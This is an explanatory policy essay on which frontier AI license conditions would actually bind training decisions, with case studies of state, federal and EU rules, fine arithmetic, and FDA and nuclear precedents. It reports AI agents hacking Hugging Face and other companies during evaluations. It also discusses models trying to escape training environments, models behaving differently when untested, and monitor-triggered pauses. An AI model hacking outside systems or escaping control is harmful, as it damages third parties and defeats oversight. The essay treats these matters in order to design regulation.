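# Which Frontier AI License Conditions Would Bind Training Decisions

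## License conditions and the decisions that make up a training run

A license is permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids. Governments license nuclear reactors, banks and airline pilots, and since 2023 some legislators and researchers have argued that they should also license frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the work of building them. *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, by the RAND policy analyst Gregory Smith (2024), gave an early account of what a US regime might contain. According to Smith, supporters of licensing worry that some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that rules that apply only afterward would come too late.

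A license usually comes with requirements, called license conditions. A holder that breaches one can lose the license temporarily (suspension) or permanently (revocation).

Licensing differs from other kinds of regulation even when the requirement is the same. Suppose the law tells a developer to test a half-trained model for the ability to break into computer systems. Under a reporting duty, the developer sends the results to an agency and may continue training whatever they are. If the only sanction is a fine, the developer may decide that skipping the test is worth the money. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would set ordinary penalties of up to $2 million a day for systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Six weeks of breach at the full rate would come to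 $84 million, less than the computing bill for the cheapest system the bill covers. (The daily penalty for defying an emergency order would be ten times as high.) Under liability law, a court considers whether the developer took reasonable care only after somebody has suffered damage. Under a license, a developer that skips the test risks losing its right to continue the run, and the agency can act before anyone is harmed.

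A license must also specify what it covers, which can be a company, an activity or a single product. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a federal charter for AI companies, modeled on the licensing of national banks and renewable every ten years, with separate approval before the release of high-risk systems. She has yet to introduce the framework as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) takes no position on licensing, but it also favors using the company as the trigger for frontier rules, because companies change more slowly than models do. The rules could apply, for instance, to any company spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. What a license covers determines whether revoking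 it would stop one training run or every run the company has going.

### From the data center to release

Smith divided the making of a frontier model into three stages that a government could license: acquiring and setting up the hardware, training the model, and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need a second license to train a model in one of them and a third to offer the finished model to customers. A government could instead issue one license before development begins and make the developer meet requirements throughout to keep it.

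Training has grown more complicated since he wrote. Developers once spent roughly 99 percent of a model's training computation on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share spent on later training at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to rise. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, often using software tools, a scoring system grades the results, and the training process uses the grades to adjust the model. For licensing purposes, a training run includes both pretraining and later training, and it consists of a series of decisions that a regulator could treat separately.

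A developer first builds or rents a cluster of specialized chips, and a regulator could forbid frontier training in any data center without a license. Reversing the decision to build or rent is expensive. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argued that a one-gigawatt cluster is really only economical for a frontier training run, since it is too big to be optimal for serving a finished model to users. If so, a developer refused a license after construction would lose most of its investment. A company with enough paying customers could probably use the chips for something else, so the loss may be smaller than his argument implies.

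A refusal before pretraining starts wastes no training computation; the developer mostly loses time. A regulator could forbid the start until the developer has met stated requirements, or restrict what goes into the model. Belfield's example is biological sequence data, which can affect whether the model gains dangerous biological abilities. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (the fit between a system's behavior and human intentions). He called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that he would extend it if safety progress fell short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Because Anthropic chose the delay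 and its length, this is evidence of what one company will accept voluntarily, but weak evidence of how a company would respond to a regulator's refusal.

During pretraining, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Runs routinely fail midway and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so halting one is technically ordinary. A regulator could forbid training beyond a given checkpoint until the developer has tested it; Smith wanted licenses to depend on verified evaluations at regular intervals during training. Such a stop would leave chips idle and delay the run by weeks, but the developer would keep the work done up to the checkpoint. It is less clear how much the tests would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's capabilities are hardest to ascertain during training, and that some may be indeterminate until it is over. This is a reason not to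 rely on any single result, but a weak argument against testing, since, as Belfield points out, forecasts from computation and data are imperfect and surprises happen during runs.

The tests themselves can do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, and that Anthropic staff who reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs found that Claude had hacked three organizations. A regulator could forbid this sort of test on any system that can reach the open internet, since no later order can undo a break-in.

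Developers make similar choices in RL when they decide which tasks to reward and what the model may access while attempting them. A regulator could forbid whole classes of task, such as intrusion into live systems, or forbid internet access and the use of real credentials. Removing a task before RL starts takes little work. Once the model has trained on the task, the skill is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, and the surest way to remove it is to return to a checkpoint from before RL and repeat that stage without the task. On the 2025 estimates, this would discard perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the run's computation, and the share could well be higher today.

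A run has no natural end, either. If results look promising, the developer can extend it with more data or another round of RL. A regulator could cap total computation and require fresh permission beyond the cap, and reversal would be cheap, because the developer can keep the earlier checkpoint and discard the later one. Counting is the hard part. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include:

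- the computation that generates synthetic training data;
- the stretch a developer repeats after a failure;
- an experimental technique that yields no gain;
- updates to a model that keeps learning after release.

These questions can all be answered, but each answer gives companies a line to stay just below. A cap can also miss small models that are highly capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, a vetoed California bill with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations.

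Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that developed it, can begin well before customers have access. Employees may have the model write code, watch for intruders or help to design its successor. A regulator could forbid some or all of these uses until the developer has assessed the risks. Such a ban would hinder the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier; its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Amodei's outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A developer can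 switch a model off quickly, but it is harder to withdraw the code the model wrote, the algorithms it found and the models that developers trained with them.

At release, a regulator could forbid a company to sell the model, limit who can buy it, or forbid publication of the weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, though it would lose the revenue. If the company has published the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone may already have downloaded and modified them, and the company can't recall those copies.

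### A license for release alone

Some proposals in Congress would have the government check models at release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before its first release or after a substantial modification. To deploy the model, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would receive information about how the developer trained the model, but the permission concerns deployment. A company could therefore train as it would have anyway, use the model internally, and accept a wait of a month or two before release.

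Smith described this gap in 2024, using the example of a competing country that steals a frontier model from a computing cluster with serious security holes. The thief would not need a deployment license. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company can also profit from a model it never releases, for example by trading on financial markets. The AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown bill that involves no license, shows how the same boundary can exclude the event that prompted a law. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model.

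A release license would still have some influence on training. Developers spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on frontier systems, and most need customers to recover the money. A developer that expects its model to fail a test for help with biological weapons has a reason to filter the data before pretraining, when the change takes little work, rather than risk that a later fix will fail. This influence weakens as internal use becomes more valuable, and it disappears for a model that the company never intends to sell.

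Smith also described a way to give deployment licenses more influence over training, in which the government licenses only deployment but imposes retroactive requirements on how, and how securely, the developer trained the model. The agency would publish its requirements before the run, and the developer would keep records as it trained and have to include them in its application for release. A developer that saved its checkpoints can test them months later, but nobody can show after the fact that intruders stayed out of a cluster that kept no access logs. A developer that wants to sell the model therefore has to set up the logs before training starts.

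The file might hold what Belfield says companies could disclose before a run: expected dates and computation, a description of the data, predicted capabilities, the location of the cluster, security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. He argues that companies already have all of this information. He proposed disclosure without a power of refusal, but an agency could use the same file to check the application against the plan. Computation, duration and dataset size should roughly fit the predicted capabilities, and a mismatch would justify questions.

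Reaching back in this way has weaknesses. Requirements that an agency writes after a run has begun may come too late to change it. The agency would also have to refuse a finished model after the developer had paid its full cost, which makes it tempting to accept a patch instead. And a refusal would not recover stolen weights or repair the damage to a hacked company. Smith concluded that requirements should apply in one form or another at all three stages. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's outline would similarly have developers assess risks before training or internal deployment, and would let regulators block either one.

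### The legal position at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires a license to train an AI model, so the evidence on AI license conditions comes from bills, company policies and company decisions. President Trump's executive order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up voluntary government testing before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a “mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement” for developing or releasing new models. Any regulation would have to come from Congress, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). State laws require disclosures and audits from developers, and the EU's AI Act requires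 them to document their models. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would combine reporting and audits with an emergency power over development. One of its two authors, Representative Lori Trahan, is reworking it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest on training, since it would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Democrats will control both houses from January, under a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

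## How to tell whether a condition binds

Most of the frontier AI law that legislatures had enacted by the end of 2026 requires developers to write, publish or file something. A developer can meet a documentation condition of this kind while its training run goes on unchanged. A binding condition makes the developer start, run, change or stop training differently from how it otherwise would. The wording of a law is a poor guide to which kind it contains. A clause that forbids a company to develop a model without a valid filing may require only a form and a fee, while a duty to publish test results can lead a company to drop a plan that it would be embarrassed to describe. Five questions work better:

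1. Does the developer's preferred plan already comply?
2. If nobody acts, does the run proceed or stop?
3. Who judges compliance, and who can rewrite the standard?
4. Can anyone see a breach in time?
5. Does the sanction exceed what the developer gains from the breach?

A condition that matches what the developer already intends has no immediate effect. If a regulator had ordered Anthropic in November to postpone pretraining until January, the order would have changed nothing, because the company had already chosen to wait. The same order might have delayed a competitor by six weeks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the state's frontier AI law, includes the legislature's finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A condition that matches current practice can still matter later, since it stops a company from abandoning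 the practice once it becomes burdensome.

The default matters most when an agency is slow or short of staff. At a hold point, work may not continue until a named authority has accepted specified evidence, so the run stops if the authority doesn't respond. Under a reporting duty, or a power to object within a deadline, the run can proceed without a response. OpenAI's proposed federal framework of June 2026 would make developers submit models for government testing before release. But according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the testers could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. If runs stop by default, however, an agency with too few evaluators could hold up a harmless run for months.

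A developer that judges its own compliance can usually interpret the rule in its own favor, and if it also writes the rule, it can change it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that all three leading companies have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* attributes this to the lack of any external standard. ARI campaigns for such standards, so it is likely to read the record harshly.

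Whether a condition binds depends partly on when violations are discovered. Suppose a company skips a checkpoint test in February and auditors don't discover this until their annual audit in December. By then the run is over, and customers may have been using the model for months. A court can fine the company, but the model will still have any abilities the test would have detected.

### When a breach pays

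The comparison between sanction and gain needs some arithmetic. Let V be the value to the developer of its preferred plan, C the value of the best plan that complies, p the chance that the authorities detect the breach and impose a sanction, and S the cost of that sanction. Breach pays when

V − C > p × S

The left side is what the developer gains by ignoring the condition. If its preferred plan already complies, V equals C and even a token sanction is enough. The right side is the expected cost of the sanction. A $100 million fine that the authorities impose one time in five counts as $20 million.

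Suppose an illustrative developer has revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, and that delaying its next model costs a tenth of that, $17.8 million a day. Existing models would keep selling during the delay, but some customers would leave for a competitor. A fine of $1 million a day would not deter this developer from breaching the condition, even if the authorities were certain to impose it. A fine of $10 million a day would still be $7.8 million less than the cost of delay. Losing permission to operate may be enough. If each day of breach led to a day without any sales, the sanction would be $178 million, and the breach would become unprofitable once the chance of a sanction rose above one in ten.

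A suspension deters a developer from breaking a license condition only if it lasts longer than the delay the developer avoided or applies to more than the run in question. If a developer skips a 30-day hold and the regulator later suspends the same run for 30 days, the developer is roughly as well off as if it had complied, and it avoids the delay entirely whenever the regulator fails to notice.

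The law can also count violations separately. If detection were certain and the illustrative developer were fined $1 million per day for each of 18 simultaneous breaches, the fines would just exceed its gain. With an even chance of detection, it would take 36 breaches. Criminal liability works differently. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, but an executive who risks prison may refuse to approve a breach that would be profitable for the company. Plenty of companies obey the law without doing this calculation, or fear the reaction of investors and government customers more than they fear a court. Those reactions belong in S, though nobody can estimate them well.

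### Rules that leave the plan to the company

Most frontier AI laws are a form of what Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called management-based regulation in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). This kind of regulation requires a firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them, rather than prescribing its equipment or methods or limiting results such as tons of pollution. US food safety rules, for example, require meat processors to identify the points at which contamination could occur. Coglianese and Lazer argued that the approach suits industries where firms differ a lot and regulators have trouble measuring results. That description fits frontier AI, where methods change quickly, companies know far more about their models than any agency does, and nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.

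Management-based rules depend on firms planning seriously. Some require only a plan, while others make the firm carry it out or let a regulator reject it. If the public goal conflicts with the firm's interests, the firm may produce a plan that looks good but changes little, so someone still has to check.

Kimberly Krawiec took the more pessimistic view in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). US law treats companies more leniently when they have codes of conduct, staff training and internal monitoring. Krawiec found little evidence that these programs reduced misconduct, and argued that companies could use them largely as window dressing, to win legal protection and a good reputation. She argued that this harms society both because the law deters too little and because firms spend heavily on compliance. She wrote about corporate misconduct in general, but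 AI developers have the same temptation wherever a law rewards having a safety framework and nobody examines its contents.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed frontier AI laws on a shared template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first, California's SB 53, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company defines dangerous levels of capability, tests for them, reduces the risks, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents.

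One clause of SB 53 connects test results to decisions about deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. No clause requires the developer to use its assessments to decide whether to start or continue training. The security clause comes closest to regulating the training run, because it covers unreleased weights, including those of a half-trained model, but the company chooses the level of protection.

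No official has to approve the framework, so training proceeds by default. The company can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Until it does, the existing framework has legal force, and a developer that had promised to stop training at a given level of capability but carried on would break state law. This is a real constraint, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework or make them vague.

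New York's amended RAISE Act, which largely follows California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the act omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Its least predictable part is the rulemaking power of the state's Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls broad. The department could perhaps demand more than documents. But the act's stated purpose, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is to create more transparency, and a developer would surely cite that in court to challenge a rule that stopped a training run.

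Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees this as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to verification. In the engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, lists material deviations and assesses internal controls. The company may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. Illinois has a better answer than California to the question of who judges compliance, but the company still writes most of the standard that the auditor applies.

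The engrossed bill also contains a requirement that resembles a training license, but a developer can meet it without changing anything about a training run. From January 2027, no large developer may “develop, deploy, or operate” a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. A company that let its filing lapse would breach the law by continuing a run in the state, but it can avoid this by filing on time.

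### The European commitment not to proceed

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter has wording on training that the state laws lack. Signatories commit to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks (the large-scale risks of the most capable models) are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the company must reduce them before proceeding. It must also schedule lighter tests during development, at points it can define by the amount of training computation used. Read literally, the code obliges a company to stop training a model that fails the company's own test partway through.

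The company both designs the test and grades it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both SB 53 and the European code, is an example. It defines three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control, and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for continued development and internal use. A reader can infer that unacceptable risk might end development, but the document explicitly states only that it prevents deployment, which is less than the code's own commitment. OpenAI also says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, a precaution that burdens the company.

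European officials can dispute the company's answer. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company whose tiers were far too lenient could break the law even if it followed them faithfully. The commitment not to proceed could therefore bind, but that depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to challenge a developer's judgment during a training run, when the evidence is incomplete and each week of argument is expensive.

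### The routine duties of the FRONTIER Act

The July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring much of the state template into federal law. Its framework clause would require a large developer to explain how it reviews test results to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. The clause lists no similar requirement for the decision to train.

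Other clauses do mention development. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer would need a current disclosure statement and would have to pay a fee before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would contain the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact, but nothing about safety, and the bill does not give officials the power to refuse it. None of the routine duties governs the decision to start or continue a training run. The bill lets the government stop training only through a separate emergency power for cases of imminent catastrophic risk.

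A regulator might be able to add a stopping rule for training. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for company frameworks. These must cover the listed items “at a minimum,” and an ambitious official could read that phrase as permission to go further. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow, which suggests that her office did not intend this reading. Even modest requirements would improve on SB 53 in one respect, because companies could not rewrite their frameworks to fall below the federal minimum.

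The bill would require two kinds of checks. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to see whether it had followed its own framework. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is more demanding than an audit, but a company that expects enormous benefits could use this definition to justify considerable risk.

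The IVO would report its findings and recommend corrections at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about them, and the IVO would have seven more to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would have to include that opinion in a report to the Under Secretary. The penalties apply to a developer that fails to hire an IVO, give it access or file the reports, but not to one that files a thin response and leaves the problem alone. Its refusal would be on record, but the run could continue unless the IVO saw an imminent catastrophe, which it would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

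The FRONTIER Act licenses IVOs but not developers. An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. IVOs therefore have a strong reason to report problems. ARI complains that no enacted law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The bill partly answers this complaint because it requires someone to judge whether the practices are adequate, but it doesn't require the developer to make them adequate.

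### The duties that SB 1047 attached to the start of training

California's legislature had come closer to a training condition in 2024 with SB 1047. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to install reasonable cybersecurity protections and build the ability to carry out a full shutdown, including of the training itself. Before training, the developer would also have had to write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check, state the conditions that would trigger a shutdown, and take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

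These duties would have delayed the training run of any developer that lacked security or a shutdown mechanism, because it would have had to install them rather than just describe them. A developer could also have rewritten its own protocol, but a court would have decided what counted as reasonable care. However, no agency had to approve any evidence before training began, so a developer that considered its protections adequate could have started, and a well-run company might have changed very little.

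Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in part that it failed to address smaller developers, CIO Dive reported. SB 53 followed a year later without the duties that applied before training, and it too was weakened before becoming law. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept companies' assessments of internal-use risks out of public view.

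### How large the fines are

The table compares the maximum fines with the losses of the illustrative developer, which loses $17.8 million for each day of delay. The New York figures, which are a tenth of those in the original law, come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The SB 1047 row assumes a run with $1 billion in computing costs.

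| Law | Maximum fine | Amount of delay that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1.3 hours |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1.3 hours, then 4 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | 49 seconds for each day of breach |
| FRONTIER Act, other routine duties | $1 million per violation per day | 1.3 hours for each day of breach |
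| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | 5.6 days, then 17 days |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue (or €15 million if higher) | about 110 days |

The American fines are reasonable for what the laws require. Publishing a framework costs a developer very little, so V − C is small and a $1 million penalty is reason enough to publish. The same penalty would not make the developer stop a training run, so if California added a stopping rule to SB 53 without raising the fine, the illustrative developer could treat the fine as a minor expense. SB 1047's percentage-based penalties could have been larger, but they applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a precaution without causing either would have paid nothing.

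In addition to fines, the FRONTIER Act would let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to comply with its transparency and reporting duties, which include following its own framework. If the company had published a promise to pause training in stated circumstances, a judge could in principle order it to keep that promise, and defying the order would be much riskier than paying a daily fine.

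### How documents can change conduct

Krawiec's criticism is weaker where other people can use a document against the company that wrote it. The Illinois auditor, for example, sees unredacted records, and the company has to publish a summary of the findings within 30 days. A manager who expects this is less likely to skip a scheduled test. Khan points out that such audits only test a company against its own framework and do not establish whether its public report is complete or its redactions justified.

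Employees can use the framework too. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. An engineer who thinks a training run has become too risky may only need to show that the company promised a test in its framework and didn't do it. Without a framework, the engineer would have to argue about the danger itself, on which experts disagree. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

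Liability for false statements also puts pressure on companies. California and Illinois forbid materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company has to investigate a model's risks to speak reasonably about them, and what it learns may change its plans. It may also respond to the liability by claiming less.

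There is some evidence that planning duties can work. Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), studied 14 US states that had adopted such duties for toxic chemicals and found that factories there cut their releases more than factories elsewhere. Those factories already had to report their releases to a public inventory, so outsiders could see whether the plans were working. AI developers have no comparable figure to report for catastrophic risk.

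All three mechanisms depend on how specific the document is. If a framework commits the company to halt pretraining when a checkpoint passes a named test, an auditor can look up the result and an employee can report that the run continued. A commitment to consider further measures as appropriate gives them almost nothing to check. The state laws let the developer choose either wording, and a developer that wants flexibility will choose the second.

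## Safety demonstrations required before a run may start or continue

A regulator can avoid vague promises by requiring an affirmative safety demonstration. The developer must then produce evidence that the risk is acceptable, and it may not train if the evidence falls short. If the regulator has to prove danger instead, a company may continue a run that nobody understands well enough to object to.

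Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose the regulator will accept a model that tries to break out of its training environment in no more than one task in a thousand, and the developer runs 100 test tasks without seeing an attempt. A regulator that had to prove danger would have no case, so training would continue. But a model that tried to escape in 3 percent of tasks would still get through 100 tests without an attempt about one time in twenty. If r is the true rate of attempts, the chance of n clean tests in a row is

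(1 − r)^n

and this drops below 5 percent when n reaches about 3/r. The developer would need some 3,000 clean tests to show that the rate was below one in a thousand. If it had the burden of proof, it would have to run the other 2,900 before training any further. (The tests would also have to resemble real training tasks, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it.)

OpenAI adopted a small version of this rule in August 2026. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that the model did anything wrong (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

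A requirement to demonstrate safety will hold up some harmless runs, because a developer with a safe model but poor evidence is in the same position as one with a dangerous model. It also favors companies that can afford large testing teams.

### What the developer would have to show

In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose that a regulator set limits for certain large-scale risks and that companies show they are keeping the risks below those limits, both when developing a high-risk system and when deploying it. The evidence could come from the model's behavior, its internal workings or the way the developer trained it. The company would also give evidence about itself, including its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. It can provide much of this evidence about itself before it has a model, which makes the proposal easier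 to apply to the start of a run.

Risk limits are hard to set because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. A regulator that demanded a risk below one in 10,000 a year would receive guesses. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, requires the developer to explain why anyone should believe its conclusion. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

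Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), described four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make:

- the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe;
- the developer's controls would prevent one;
- the model could cause one despite the controls, but can be trusted not to;
- trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

Developers can usually support the inability argument with ordinary capability tests, but they can no longer make it once models become capable enough. OpenAI has reached that point for cyberattacks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra, the company's September model, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A developer in that position has to argue from its controls or from the model's character, and the evidence for both is weaker.

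Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment, though they said developers could adapt their method to decisions about whether to continue training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) said developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and they counted design, training and fine-tuning as development.

A company could write a safety case for its own use without any licensing requirement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could move toward licensing in steps. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, and outside assessors could comment on it. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they do with rocket launches and some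 high-risk biological experiments. A run would then go ahead only if regulators were assured that its risks were low enough.

Belfield argued that the assessment would add little to a developer's work, because companies already plan expensive runs carefully. That is plausible for notification and for writing the assessment, but not for preapproval, where the main burden is the delay or loss of a run that the regulator refuses. Adding preapproval therefore turns a documentation requirement into a condition that could bind training decisions.

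### Drug trials and reactors

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that includes its laboratory and animal results and its trial plan. Under 21 CFR 312.40, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial. Section 312.42 allows a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. To keep a trial from starting on the second ground, a reviewer must notice the missing information within the 30 days.

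Lapteva and Pariser's *Investigational New Drug Applications* (2016) examined roughly 1,400 applications that the FDA's drug center received over one year, about 9 percent of which the agency had placed on hold. This figure understates the FDA's influence, since reviewers generally try to settle problems by discussion first, and many companies consult the agency before they file. Once the FDA imposes a hold, the default reverses, and the company may not proceed until it has corrected the deficiencies and the agency has given it permission.

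Reactors licensed under 10 CFR Part 52 start with the stricter default. A company receives a single license to build and run the plant, but section 52.103(g) forbids the company to operate it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in the license. The company must carry out a specified inspection, test or analysis for each criterion. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for example, the resistance to flow in certain emergency cooling lines had to fall within a stated range.

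The NRC licensed Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in February 2012. Unit 3 had 398 of these items and Unit 4 had 364. The NRC made its finding for Unit 3 on August 3, 2022, and for Unit 4 on July 28, 2023. The company could not load fuel into either reactor until the NRC had made the finding for that unit, even though the company and its partners had spent tens of billions of dollars on the project. Each finding came within about two weeks of the company's last submission, because inspectors had checked the work during construction. The project finished roughly seven years late, mainly because of trouble with construction and the bankruptcy of the reactor's designer, Westinghouse.

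For AI, the appropriate default depends on how much damage a run could do before anyone intervened. During pretraining, a model usually has no tools to act with, and the developer can halt the run and go back to a checkpoint. A 30-day waiting period might be enough for that stage, provided the agency can impose a hold. During RL, the model may execute code and practice attacking software, and the damage from an escape can't be reversed. An agency could reasonably make the developer wait for a positive finding before starting RL.

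A review deadline also requires an agency that can read the developer's file in time. If six overworked reviewers let 95 percent of runs through because they had no time to examine them, the approval rate would be the same as if they had examined every run and found 95 percent in order. Making runs wait for approval exposes a staff shortage quickly, because developers complain about the delays. Congress might respond by hiring more evaluators or weakening the requirement.

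The NRC could state in 2012 what a safe cooling line at Vogtle would do because engineers understood the reactor's design and the physics of cooling it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI models, so nobody can say which score on a test of deception separates a safe model from a dangerous one. But part of an AI safety demonstration could follow the Vogtle pattern. A license could require that a training cluster has no route to the open internet, that staff respond to an alarm within half an hour, and that they can stop the run on command, all of which an inspector could check. The developer would still need to argue that the model's own behavior is safe.

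### Evidence about a model that does not exist yet

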